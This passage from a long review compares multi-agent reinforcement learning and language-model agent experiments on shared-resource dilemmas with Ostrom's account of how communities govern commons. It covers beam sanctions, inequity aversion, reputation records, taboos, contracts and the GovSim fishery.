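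It would be better still to count apples taken from sparse patches separately, because a sanction that protects the commons should depend on the damage done. Taking one apple of many does little damage, but taking the last one ends the patch.

Perolat and colleagues did not publish this measurement, but two features of their experiment suggest the likely result. The agents had no memory, so they could not know what a target had just eaten. And in the run with one armed agent, that agent harvested the most, so every hit landed on an agent that collected less than the shooter. In the Indiana experiments with people, by contrast, most fines fell on heavy investors.

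Perolat and colleagues combined policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in every proportion, and recorded the average harvest of each type. Late in training, after 3,000 episodes, an agent harvested more by using the beam, no matter how many others used it, so in equilibrium all twelve agents use it. But the group's total harvest was highest when five agents used the beam and seven did not.

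The agents overuse the beam because most of its benefit goes to the agent that fires it, whereas in a village the usual worry is that too few people will punish. The beam affected harvests as one would expect of a weapon. Once more than five agents had given it up, each further agent that did so raised the harvests of those still using it and lowered the harvests of the others that had given it up.

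Earlier in training, agents that fired the beam had helped the others. After 500 episodes, replacing an agent that used the beam with one that did not lowered the harvests of all the other agents, with or without a beam. Firing presumably helped by keeping down the number of harvesters, though the agents were not firing in response to any offence.

A village in this position could appoint five guards, forbid everyone else to carry a weapon, and rotate guard duty so that nobody stayed poor. The twelve agents cannot do this, because any agent that gives up the beam alone ends up worse off, and none of them can propose that seven give it up together.

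### Agents that mind falling behind

A year later, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to give agents a reason to punish other than taking the victim's apples. They used a similar apple game with five agents and replaced the time-out with a fine. Each hit took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, while an apple was worth 1 point.

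Agents that cared only about their own points did not find a good outcome, even though they had the beam. The researchers then changed what some agents learned from. Economists had proposed that people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser extent, dislike earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these feelings envy and guilt. With *N* agents, an envious agent learns from

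*u* = *r* − (*α*/(*N* − 1)) × (the sum of the amounts by which others are ahead),

where *r* is its ordinary reward. The comparison uses a running total of each agent's recent rewards that gradually fades. The best results came with *α* at 5.

Suppose one of five agents has a running total 8 points higher than the other four, who are level. Each envious agent among the four loses (5/4) × 8 = 10 points at every step. If one of them fines the leader, it gives up 1 point and the leader drops far behind. The punisher is then 1 point behind the remaining three, so it loses 3.75 points per step instead of 10, and punishment now benefits it almost at once.

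In this game, envy greatly increased the number of apples eaten and made the stock last longer. One envious agent among the five was enough. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. In a second game, where agents had to clean a polluted aquifer before apples would grow, guilt worked and envy did not. Hughes and colleagues think this is because a fine can discourage taking but does not make cleaning more attractive.

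The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for falling behind. An agent that incurs the loss later cannot easily connect it to the overharvesting that caused it, so it does not learn to punish at the right moment.

Under this order, the agents lost much of their gain in apples to fines, as people did when the Indiana experimenters let them punish each other but not talk. The fine was 50 apples for every offence, far from the light first penalty Ostrom describes.

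It is less certain than the results suggest that the envious agent singled out overharvesters. Hughes and colleagues gave two reasons why it might: harvesting less may be the best way to avoid the punisher, and punishers have reason to avoid provoking one another. But their mathematical argument assumes this targeting, and they did not report how fines varied with harvests. Their formula also defines a slightly different target. An envious agent dislikes any agent that is ahead, even one that collects a great deal from a dense patch without harming it, but does not dislike a poor agent that eats the last apple in a corner. The regression proposed for the time-out beam would be just as useful here, with separate terms for how much the target took and how much damage it did.

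Agents can arguably discover monitoring and sanctions even if their designer gave them the motive. Hughes and colleagues did not program any agent to police the others. An envious agent had to learn to find, face and hit agents that were doing better, and its targets had to learn to harvest differently. People also come to a commons with feelings about fairness, and we still credit villagers with inventing their institutions even though evolution and upbringing supplied the resentment. Crawford and Ostrom's model of norms also relies on such motives.

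The built-in motive, however, explains nearly all of this behavior. It rewards an agent for bringing down whoever is ahead, which the beam does. The researchers also let agents see every player's running total at each step, in effect a public record of recent earnings. Real irrigators have to work out who is taking too much, which the 2017 agents could not do. These agents are best described as having learned to enforce using a motive and a record that the researchers supplied. Hughes and colleagues left open whether such a motive could arise if agents evolved over generations, which would be a much stronger kind of discovery.

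A designer can also give agents a disposition, such as trust, without changing the reward. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes a grid game in which every agent earns reward only for what it collects, but some have a built-in trust mechanism. Over 30 runs, these agents clashed less than otherwise identical learners without the mechanism, and they left more of the resource at the end of an episode. So even when an experimenter calls agents "selfish" because they were rewarded only for their own harvest, the experimenter may have built in part of their cooperation.

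### The case for trial and error

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiment sometimes avoided ruin even though they could not negotiate. Researchers usually explain successful commons by negotiation, but other animals also solve such problems. Perolat and colleagues therefore suggest that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough, and that human communities may need less sophistication than the usual account implies.

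This result is a fair challenge to the view that a commons must collapse without government or private ownership, but it is a much weaker account of how communities govern themselves. The agents saved the apples by removing one another or by keeping others away from the best places, and harvests became more unequal as exclusion became more effective. The communities Ostrom studied also excluded people, but they had to persuade their members to keep the arrangement, and members who get almost nothing have little reason to agree.

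The agents could also fail without lasting harm, because the game restored every apple after each episode. About 600 episodes passed between the start of the collapse and the start of the recovery. A village that empties its only lake can't start over, so people who share a real commons have to learn through mistakes small enough for the resource to survive, as the fishers at Alanya did.

In a later review of the field, Hertz and colleagues wrote that neither game theory nor reinforcement learning gives reason to expect cooperation from fully self-interested agents in a social dilemma. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible because the 2017 agents kept the apples growing, but not really by cooperating.

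Newer experiments make the recovery look less dependable. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and the recovery with the learning method used in 2017, though in a single run. When they used PPO, which has since become a standard method, the agents collapsed into overharvesting and did not recover, even with much longer training and different settings.

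A likely reason, in their view, is that the older method keeps a store of past experience and goes on learning from it, including experience from when apples were plentiful, while PPO learns from recent play and then discards it. Once everyone is stripping patches, recent play contains hardly any examples of restraint being rewarded. If this is right, the recovery depended partly on a technical choice with no obvious counterpart in a village, except perhaps old people's memories of what the lake used to be like.

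Caftory and colleagues got PPO agents out of the trap by replacing their reward. A separate network learned from whole episodes ranked by the group's total harvest, then rewarded each agent at every step. In one version, it learned to give less reward for an apple when no others were nearby. The researchers didn't write a rule about sparse patches, but they did supply the group's goal, so the agents didn't find their way out by pursuing their own interests.

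### How many agents can manage without rules?

Group size seems to matter as much as the learning method. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), PPO agents with memory played a commons level from Melting Pot. Training began with one player and added others one at a time. With two, three or four agents, the apples lasted in all five runs. With five to seven, the agents ate all the apples early in the episode and none grew back.

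As at the lake, each new neighbour increases the temptation to overharvest, but the apple game has no single growth rate from which to calculate the tipping point. Willis and colleagues imposed reward sharing on the seven agents and found that they recovered fully only when each kept no more than about 29% of its reward, with the rest split equally among the others. At that limit, an agent valued an apple it ate two and a half times as much as one a neighbour ate.

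Even then, seven agents together collected less than one agent alone. With rewards fully shared, all seven would have earned more if one had harvested as it did when alone and the other six had stood in an empty corner. In 2017, agents had learned to reduce the number of harvesters through violence. Here, six agents only had to stay idle, but independent learners did not discover this.

In these games, agents only have to limit how much they take. A commons often needs work as well, such as digging canals. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learners would do such work. Its grid has a nourishing plant that a useless weed tends to crowd out, and a less rewarding wild plant that grows by itself. Agents can carry and drop water and seeds, and they can remove plants. Each agent's only reward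 is for what it eats, minus small penalties for its actions.

Groups of four agents learned to farm, removing weeds in summer, spreading seeds and water in winter, and moving around less as their crops grew. They did so only when wild food was scarce and they gave future rewards enough weight. The successful groups had a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away kept 61% of its value, compared with 0.66% under the 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used. Once farming was established, the agents kept farming even after wild food became plentiful again.

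Farming did not appear in groups of more than about five agents. Anyone could eat the crop, so some agents left the work to others, and there were soon too few workers. The limit rose to about ten when agents started each episode where they had finished the last one. Hamon and colleagues then let successful agents copy themselves and removed unsuccessful ones. Freeloaders could multiply under the same rules as farmers, but farming still spread, and the population grew to the simulation's maximum of 32 agents.

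The researchers describe this copying as a minimal form of social learning. It is also a rule, which they supplied, about who enters and leaves the population. The farmers themselves learned to maintain a shared resource, which the apple games do not test. But as far as the results show, they had no limit on harvests, no agreed division of labour and no penalty for an agent that ate without working. Small groups could manage without any of these. Both studies found a limit on group size near five. The games differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but both limits are far below the 50 users in the smallest communities that Ostrom studied.

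### Dividing the pools in a network

In most real commons, people share each pool with only some of the other users. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) models a network of 50 users in which each user shares a pool with its neighbours, so the pools overlap. Contributors add to every pool they belong to, the pools grow, and the users then receive shares.

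These users are much simpler than the deep reinforcement learners the title might suggest. Each compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour's choice of whether to contribute if the neighbour did better. The only deep learner is an outside planner, which decides how to divide every pool and learns from the average wealth of the whole population.

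Oin and colleagues first tried two fixed rules. Under equal shares, nobody had a reason to contribute, and both cooperation and wealth fell to almost nothing. Shares in proportion to contributions kept about half the users contributing, but inequality was severe, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 means everyone has the same).

The second result is surprising, because benefits in proportion to contributions did very well in the field studies. The cause is a poverty trap. A user with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to contribute, and also uses up some of its wealth each round. Under the proportional rule, a user who contributes nothing receives nothing, so in the model its wealth falls from 20 units to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and then 2.2. After those four rounds, it can never contribute again. A short lapse therefore excludes a user permanently, whereas graduated sanctions let offenders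 return to good standing.

The trained planner did far better. In a network where a few users have very many neighbours, it brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient down to about 0.3. Without guidance, however, it failed in all eight training runs, and on average only 5% of users ended up contributing. It succeeded in seven of eight runs when it could learn from three hand-written rules and imitate them early on. One of these rules already shifted between equal and proportional shares according to the state of the pool, and the planner failed every time without it. The planner therefore seems to have refined a known solution more than it discovered a new one.

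Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's decisions with a simpler rule. In some conditions, a pool around a user with few neighbours reserves a large share for that user. Pools around moderately connected users mostly reward contributions, with some equal sharing when people are poor. Pools around the best-connected users share more equally when wealth is high. This rule held up better than the planner on new networks and over much longer periods.

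Shares that vary with local wealth and position are close to Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions. The users she studied worked out such rules themselves, from what they knew about their fields and neighbours. In the network, the planner sees everyone's wealth and sets the shares, and the users can only decide whether to contribute.

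## What reinforcement learners do with institutions built for them

Reinforcement learners given only a beam mostly use it to compete for food. Several research groups have therefore built one part of an institution into the game, such as a public record or a reward for punishing offenders, and tested whether agents learn to use it.

### A public record of who cleaned

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, tested monitoring in Clean Up, a game that both agents and people played. Five players eat apples in an orchard, but apples grow only while a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean. In the agents' version, an apple's chance of growing back at each step falls from 3% when the river is clean to zero when pollution fills 32% of it. Cleaning means leaving the orchard, so each player would rather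 leave it to the others. When all five people in a group cleaned, they ate about 372 apples each, and when none did, about 110. A person who left the work to the other four ate about 466. (The researchers counted anyone who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps as not cleaning.)

In one condition, each player had a different colour, and all players could see how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the other, people saw the rest of the group in a single colour and could see only their own cleaning record, while agents received records only for players within nine squares. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, and 120 people played in both.

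| Average per group and episode | Agents, full record | Agents, limited record | People, full record | People, own record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The full record raised the agents' earnings by 78% and people's by 25%. (The two versions differed in length and growth rates, so the agents' totals are not comparable with people's.)

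People said they worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when everyone could see it. The agents had no such concern until the researchers wrote one into their reward. Each agent learned from

*u* = *r* − *α* × (its shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − *β* × (its excess above that average),

where *r* is its reward from the game. With *α* at about 2.7 and *β* at about 0.18, falling behind cost an agent 15 times as much as getting ahead by the same amount. The agents calculated this penalty from the cleaning record, so limiting the record also weakened the motive.

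The experiment therefore does not show that agents would learn by themselves to care about a public record. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present the same experiment again in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They note that most learning agents do not cooperate in Clean Up at all, and they list as a limitation that their own agents know from the start that cleaning earns a good reputation.

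Players in both conditions could also fine one another. An agent gave up 1 point to take 50 from another, and a person gave up 4 to take 40. Players can target fines better when they can tell who has been cleaning, so some of the improvement may have come from better-targeted fines. The experiment did not vary the fines, so it could not separate this effect from other effects of knowing who cleaned.

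Nobody told the players how to share the work. Hertz and colleagues point out that having the same few players always clean would save walking but leave them with fewer apples, whereas a rotation treats everyone equally. McKee and colleagues report that both agents and people took turns more when they had the full record, and that groups that took turns more earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easy to learn because a cleaner's return to the orchard reliably signals that apples will soon run short. Dividing the river into territories is harder to learn because agents that start by wandering at random will almost never stay in five separate stretches long enough to discover that it works.

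The turn-taking scores support rotation among the agents but hardly among people. If each of five players were equally likely to enter the river next, the score would be about 0.59. People with the full record scored 0.62, and their small gain might mean only that they spread the cleaning more evenly. The agents scored 0.75, well above chance. They seem to have found a rotation for themselves, after the researchers had supplied the record and a reason to care about it.

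### A bounty for catching offenders

Seeing who shirks is of little use unless someone punishes them, and each player would normally rather leave that to the others. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, dealt with this by rewarding agents for punishing. Eight agents collect 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous. An agent that eats it gets only 1 point from other berries, starting 100 steps later. The delay makes it very hard for agents to connect the loss with the berry that caused it.

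The researchers made eating this berry an offence. After an agent eats one, the other agents see it marked in a different colour, but it can't see the mark itself. When an agent hits another with the beam, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

These payoffs encourage agents to aim at marked targets. A shooter that ignored the marks would profit only if more than 57% of its targets were marked. The payoffs also encourage compliance. A forbidden berry is worth 4 points, so an agent does better to leave it alone once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%, even if it has learned nothing about the poison.

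Agents without a taboo on the poisonous berry never learned to avoid it. Agents with the taboo first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the berry. An agent that could not trace the poison's effects to the berry had no reason to observe the taboo until others enforced it.

In a third condition, the researchers also outlawed a harmless berry, which they called a "silly rule". Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned than agents with one, and by late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. The group's total reward was also significantly higher in the third and fourth tenths of training, even though a correct punishment still lowers that total by 20 points. The reward advantage did not last. Some populations with only the useful rule went back to punishing innocent agents,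 while those with both rules did not.

Köster and colleagues think the second taboo helps because it gives agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. It may also delay a problem that Crawford and Ostrom raised, that monitors who earn only by catching offenders have little reason to watch once everyone behaves.

The game is not really a commons, however, because the berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them, and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. Agents that enforce this taboo might not enforce a catch limit, which would require them to give something up for the group. Every offence also carries the same penalty, worth almost nine berries, so the game does not test graduated sanctions.

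Köster and colleagues compare their design to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals enforced it. The agents had more help than the Icelanders, because the game also identified every offender.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out for themselves which acts were offences. They could see a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have hit another with the beam, including what the potential shooter saw and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent earned a bonus for hitting others when its classifier predicted disapproval, and in most runs lost twice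 as much for hitting them when it did not.

The classifier gives equal weight to punished and unpunished scenes, although punishment is much rarer, so it tends to label a scene as disapproved if agents punish it more often than average, even if they rarely do. Suppose agents punish on 2% of all occasions, but on 3% of those when the target has been idle. A classifier that picks up this difference will treat idleness as an offence, and its owner will then earn a bonus for punishing idle agents. Small accidents of early play can grow into norms this way. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

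The agents played Allelopathic Harvest, a 16-player berry-planting game from Melting Pot, and a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The group therefore needs enough agents to plant, and most of them to plant the same colour. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has planted recently and which colour they planted.

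Over 20 runs of the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. Agents with classifiers earned more than agents without them, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They fired about as often, so the gain must have come from firing at different targets. In the Clean Up game, the improvement was smaller when each agent learned only from the sanctions it had witnessed. A shared record helps agents learn the norm faster than personal experience alone.

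This is closer to a norm than a territory held by one armed agent, since each agent punishes what the group tends to punish. But it is not a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, because nobody chose it. Some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and they had no way to discuss a change. Every hit also goes on the record as disapproval, even when the agent only wanted a rival's berries. How the agents see can also affect the outcome. In an earlier study of the same game that Hertz and colleagues describe, groups converged more often on brightly coloured berries than on dull ones.

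### A rule on display

In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues made the rule visible to agents in their version of the berry game. A block in the centre of the map, called an altar, shows the colour that agents should plant. An agent that steps on the altar keeps the image in memory. A shooter gains a net 10 points for hitting an agent of any other colour, including grey, and loses 10 for hitting an agent of the approved colour. The target loses 10 points either way.

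The researchers compared this with a game that had the same rewards and penalties for hitting others but no altar, and with one that had no such rewards or penalties. Without rewards and penalties, agents never settled on a colour. With them, over 95% of the berries were the approved colour halfway through an episode, whether or not there was an altar. Most of the agreement on a colour therefore came from the rewards and penalties.

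The altar brought some further improvement. Agents with an altar earned more throughout training than those without one, and fewer of them were idle or planted the wrong colour. They also punished correctly more and more often as training continued, whereas agents without an altar gradually stopped punishing.

The agents may not have learned to read the altar. It showed red throughout this comparison, and the bounties also favoured red, so an agent could have learned whom to punish without looking at it. A better test would change the altar's colour between episodes and check whether agents changed their targets after visiting it.

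A displayed rule also depends on people following it. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes a farming simulation for language-model agents that separates the text of a rule from its authority. In one experiment, the other farmers ignore the only institution that approves crops and criticise anyone who follows its guidance. In another, there are several such institutions, but the other farmers all follow the same one. Agents with an added component for identifying which institution has authority generally followed the right one more often than agents without it. In *Altared Environments*, the payments determine in advance which institution has authority.

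### What a public ruling leaves out

A displayed rule can partly fulfil Ostrom's sixth principle, quick and low-cost conflict resolution. Agents that prefer different colours might otherwise punish one another indefinitely, and a short walk to the altar settles which colour is right. The public record of sanctions can help in a similar but less formal way. But farmers who go to Valencia's water court may agree on the rule and still disagree about what somebody did, whether there was an excuse, or who should pay for the damage.

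Someone has to hear such disputes to settle them. In the altar game, an agent may turn grey after eating and stays grey until it plants again. An agent that has just planted a whole row of red berries and then eaten one can therefore look the same as one that has never planted anything, and the others earn 10 points for hitting either. At a hearing, the first agent could point to the row it planted.

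An agent that has followed the rule also cannot appeal or recover what it lost. If another agent hits it while it is red, both lose 10 points. In the game with poisonous berries, an unjustified hit costs the shooter 20 points and the innocent target 35. The shooter's penalties discourage false accusations but do not compensate the victim. In laboratory experiments, people who felt wrongly fined sometimes retaliated against whomever they suspected. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper about groups of language-model agents that share tools and other resources, lists punishment cascades and failures of repair among the likely problems.

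Agents also have no way to complain about the rule itself. A berry is worth 2 points to an agent that prefers its colour and 1 point to any other agent. If everyone eats the same number of red berries, the eight agents that prefer red score twice as much as the other eight. Transferring half a point per berry from the first group to the second would leave every agent with 1.5 points per berry, but the agents have no way to arrange this in the game.

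*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses a game with apples, a polluted river and marked territories, where the possible norms include payment for useful work. Experienced agents start with a strong belief in a particular set of norms, which newcomers have to infer. The game can test whether norms pass from one agent to another, but the researchers supply the first generation's norms.

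### Contracts that move rewards

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents can voluntarily accept binding contracts that transfer reward between them under conditions stated in advance.

The five fishers on the lake could use such a contract. Each ton that one of them takes above the sustainable 10 costs all five 0.4 tons apiece the next month. Suppose all five agree that anyone who takes more than 10 tons will pay each of the others 0.4 tons for every extra ton. The taker's gain becomes

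1 − 0.4 − (4 × 0.4) = −1,

and the others lose nothing. A fisher who takes 20 tons in the first month then ends the two months with 10 tons instead of 26, and each of the others has 20, as if nobody had overfished. A payment of just over 0.15 tons to each neighbour would be enough to deter overfishing, but only the full 0.4 compensates them. If everyone keeps to the limit, nobody pays anything.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general result for Markov games in which every agent can see the whole state. If the agents have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the best possible total. (In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even at points the agents did not expect to reach.)

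The result is powerful, but it assumes that agents have already reached an equilibrium, and learning agents may not get there. The researchers discuss practical difficulties with learning to use contracts and developed a training method, MOCA, that led to high total rewards in several social dilemmas. The theorem also does not cover games in which each agent sees only a small part of the map, and a contract about extra tons is useless if nobody can measure the catch.

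Contracts can also be hard to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agreement about actions may have to cover everything the agents could do in every possible state. It therefore considers agreements that only transfer rewards. In a simple version, each fisher keeps a share *k* of all income and divides the rest equally among the other four. An extra ton is then worth

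0.6*k* − 0.4(1 − *k*) = *k* − 0.4

to the fisher who takes it, so overfishing stops paying only if everyone gives away at least 60% of what they earn. More generally, if the stock multiplies by *g* and there are *n* fishers, each can keep at most *g*/*n*. The fishers do not have to define overfishing, but they have to share most of their income permanently. The contract with a limit avoids this, provided that they can agree on the limit and check it.

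In both arrangements, the transfers happen automatically and no agent can refuse to pay, so the agents do not face the enforcement problem that Ostrom's communities had to solve by watching one another and collecting fines. People in the Indiana experiments often kept agreements without any enforcement, but automatically enforced contracts cannot show whether agents would do the same.

### Messages between water valves

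Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) studied a more modest kind of help, information from neighbours, in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*. They cited Ostrom's work on irrigation as evidence that well-designed institutions can help people manage water, and applied the idea to four learning programs that control valves on a shared tank.

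The tank starts with 0.5 units of water and refills at a constant rate. An open valve takes 0.025 units per step, and each controller earns reward for the water it delivers. An episode ends when the tank is empty or after 1,000 steps. If the tank gains 0.05 units per step, it can support two open valves at a time. Four open valves would empty it in 10 steps, after delivering 0.25 units each. If four controllers took turns in pairs, each would deliver 12.5 units over the full episode.

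The study compared seven learning methods. In one, each controller learned in isolation; in three, controllers received information about their neighbours; and in the other three, they also learned to send messages. Methods with messages tended to produce more cooperation, but most systems still fell short of the full possible benefit. The exception was a method called NeurComm, when each controller's reward included a weighted share of its neighbours' rewards. It reached a stable outcome in which cooperating was best for each controller and for the system.

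Sharing rewards removes part of the conflict, so the result is not due to the messages alone. The messages also differ from talk between farmers. During training, the learning signal passes back through the message channel, which adjusts the sender's network according to how its messages affect the receiver's learning. An engineer who owns all four valves can connect them this way, but independent farmers have to decide whether to believe one another, and they can lie about how much water they need.

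### Who keeps the institution running

Designers took over much of the work of enforcement in these experiments, as the table shows for four of them.

| Experiment | Who decides what counts as an offence | How an offence becomes known | What makes enforcement happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The designers | The game marks the offender | The punisher gains 15 points |
| Trivedi and colleagues | The designers | Agents show the colour they last planted | The punisher gains 10 points |
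| Vinitsky and colleagues | The agents, through past punishments | Agents show their most recent work | A built-in bonus for punishing with the group |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | The agents that accept the contract | The game checks the conditions | The game transfers the reward |

Agents still had to learn to use these aids. In the game with poisonous berries, they had to learn to recognise marked agents, reach them, aim, and eventually avoid being marked themselves. They received no direct reward for obeying the rule, but learned to comply because other agents had learned to punish, as we would expect from Ostrom's account of quasi-voluntary compliance. This is good evidence that reinforcement learners can use an institution once it exists.

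The game's help with detection matters as much as the bounty. If the game sometimes marked innocent agents, the taboo would deter an agent only when eating the forbidden berry raised its chance of punishment by more than 11 percentage points, however often the others fired. Irrigators have to determine for themselves who broke the rules, and they sometimes get it wrong.

None of this shows that agents would create an institution. They could not set up a mark, build an altar or decide to reward punishment, although some later experiments let language-model agents vote on binding rules. The bounty also hides how hard institutions usually are to maintain. Without it, an agent that correctly punished another in the game with poisonous berries would lose 20 points and gain nothing immediately. Researchers could withdraw the bounty after training, let the agents keep learning, and measure how long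 they kept punishing.

The nearest evidence comes from Vinitsky and colleagues, who gave each agent a classifier that learned which behaviour the group disapproved of. They normally stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, and the norm lasted. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the Clean Up game, the group's reward rose sharply and then quickly fell. The researchers could not establish why. Agents may have kept hitting cooperators by accident, which trained the classifiers to label cooperation as an offence. Or offences may have become so rare that the classifiers stopped recognising them, and the old behaviour returned.

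## Monitoring and sanctions among language-model agents

A language-model agent can read about a penalty in one sentence, whereas a reinforcement learner needs many episodes to find out what the penalty does. Language-model agents can also object to a neighbour's catch without special training. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated commons called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with newer models, changed its setting and built related games with enforcement.

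### A lake with talk but no fines

Five copies of one model share a lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, which double each month. The agents choose their catches privately and fish at the same time. The program then announces what each one took, and they talk. Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the fish with grass for sheep or with clean water in a river that factories pollute.

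GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Small models such as Llama-3-8B emptied it in the first month of every run. Their agents ended with an average of 20 units each, a sixth of what they would have collected by showing restraint for a year.

Every agent learns the state of the lake and everyone's catch, so the program provides monitoring of both the stock and the users. It has no fines, so agents could do little to an overfisher except complain, and they rarely did. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify what agents using the better models said. It classified 54% of utterances as negotiation, 45% as information, and only about 1% under a category that covers both punishing others and excusing oneself. Agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject.

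Talking still helped agents protect the resource. When they couldn't talk, overuse rose by 22% among the four most successful models, because agents had mainly used their conversations to agree on a limit. People in the Indiana experiments also did much better once they could agree on a plan.

Piatti and colleagues then tested whether such an agreement would survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The group lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8 without the newcomer. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large first catch but cut back after the others talked to it, so persuasion can restrain an offender, though not reliably.

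### What newer models changed

The models in the original test are long out of date. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test and again found that large models could sustain the fishery while small ones needed help. They also found that in mixed groups, a strong model could lead a weaker one to behave more like itself. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason step by step did better than general models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, later found that even some small models could sustain the fishery, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

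In one of the best-known GovSim results, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average. They credited universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, but Silverio and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the number in the sentence.

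Some of the early collapses happened because the agents failed to calculate how much fishing the lake could sustain. Agents that don't know this amount cannot set a sensible limit, and without a limit there are no violations to monitor or punish.

### Hidden payoffs and a voted norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) deliberately made that problem harder in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Ten villagers fish a lake, and each must eat a fixed amount every day. Nobody tells them how fast the fish breed or how much a given effort will earn, so they have to infer both from what happens.

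A villager who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches

*h* = *αeR*,

where *R* is the stock and *α* is the efficiency of fishing. If the ten leave *R*⁺ fish in the lake, the next round's stock is

*R*⁺ + *rR*⁺(1 − *R*⁺/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the most the lake can hold. A villager's wealth changes each round by

*h* − *c* − *γB* − *βV*.

Here *c* is how much the villager eats, *B* is 1 if it punished somebody, and *V* is 1 if somebody punished it. A villager whose wealth falls below zero starves.

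Gupta and colleagues set *K* to 300 and *r* to 0.6 in a rich lake or 0.2 in a harsh one. Growth peaks when the lake is half full, at *rK*/4, which is 45 fish per round in the rich lake and 15 in the harsh one. Each villager can therefore take about 4.5 or 1.5 fish per round indefinitely. The listed penalty, *β*, is 10, more than two rounds of sustainable catch even in the rich lake. A run also counts as collapsed when the first villager dies, so a group can end the run by fining somebody who is poor.

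The researchers first tried agents that followed fixed rules. Each of these inspected a random peer with some probability, and might punish it for exceeding the group's limit. They also imitated success: agent *i* copied the strategy of agent *k* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*δ*(*P*ₖ − *P*ᵢ))),

where *P* is recent payoff and *δ* sets how much payoffs matter. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined faster.

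Language models then took over the decisions. The program shows each agent what a few random peers have done and earned, so agents don't choose whether to inspect. Each agent then judges who has broken the norm and names one villager to punish, or none. Agents also use the information about peers to imitate them, without the formula. At the end of the round, each agent proposes a one-sentence policy, all of them vote, and the winning text guides the next round.

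Monitoring is therefore free. The parameter list also sets *γ*, the cost of punishing, at zero. If the language models played with that value, they never had to decide who should bear the cost of enforcement.

Gupta and colleagues tested three models without imitation, without voting and without either, stopping every run at 50 rounds.

| What agents had | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither imitation nor voting | 16.2 |
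| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure, about 23 rounds for the complete system, is an inference. The researchers compare 16.2 rounds with an overall average of 21.0, and the number of runs in their statistical test is consistent with an average over all four versions. On these figures, voting helped a great deal and imitation did not. Groups that began selfish and could vote but not imitate lasted 38 rounds on average. When agents start out selfish, imitation can spread the habits of whoever caught the most that week, just before the fish run out.

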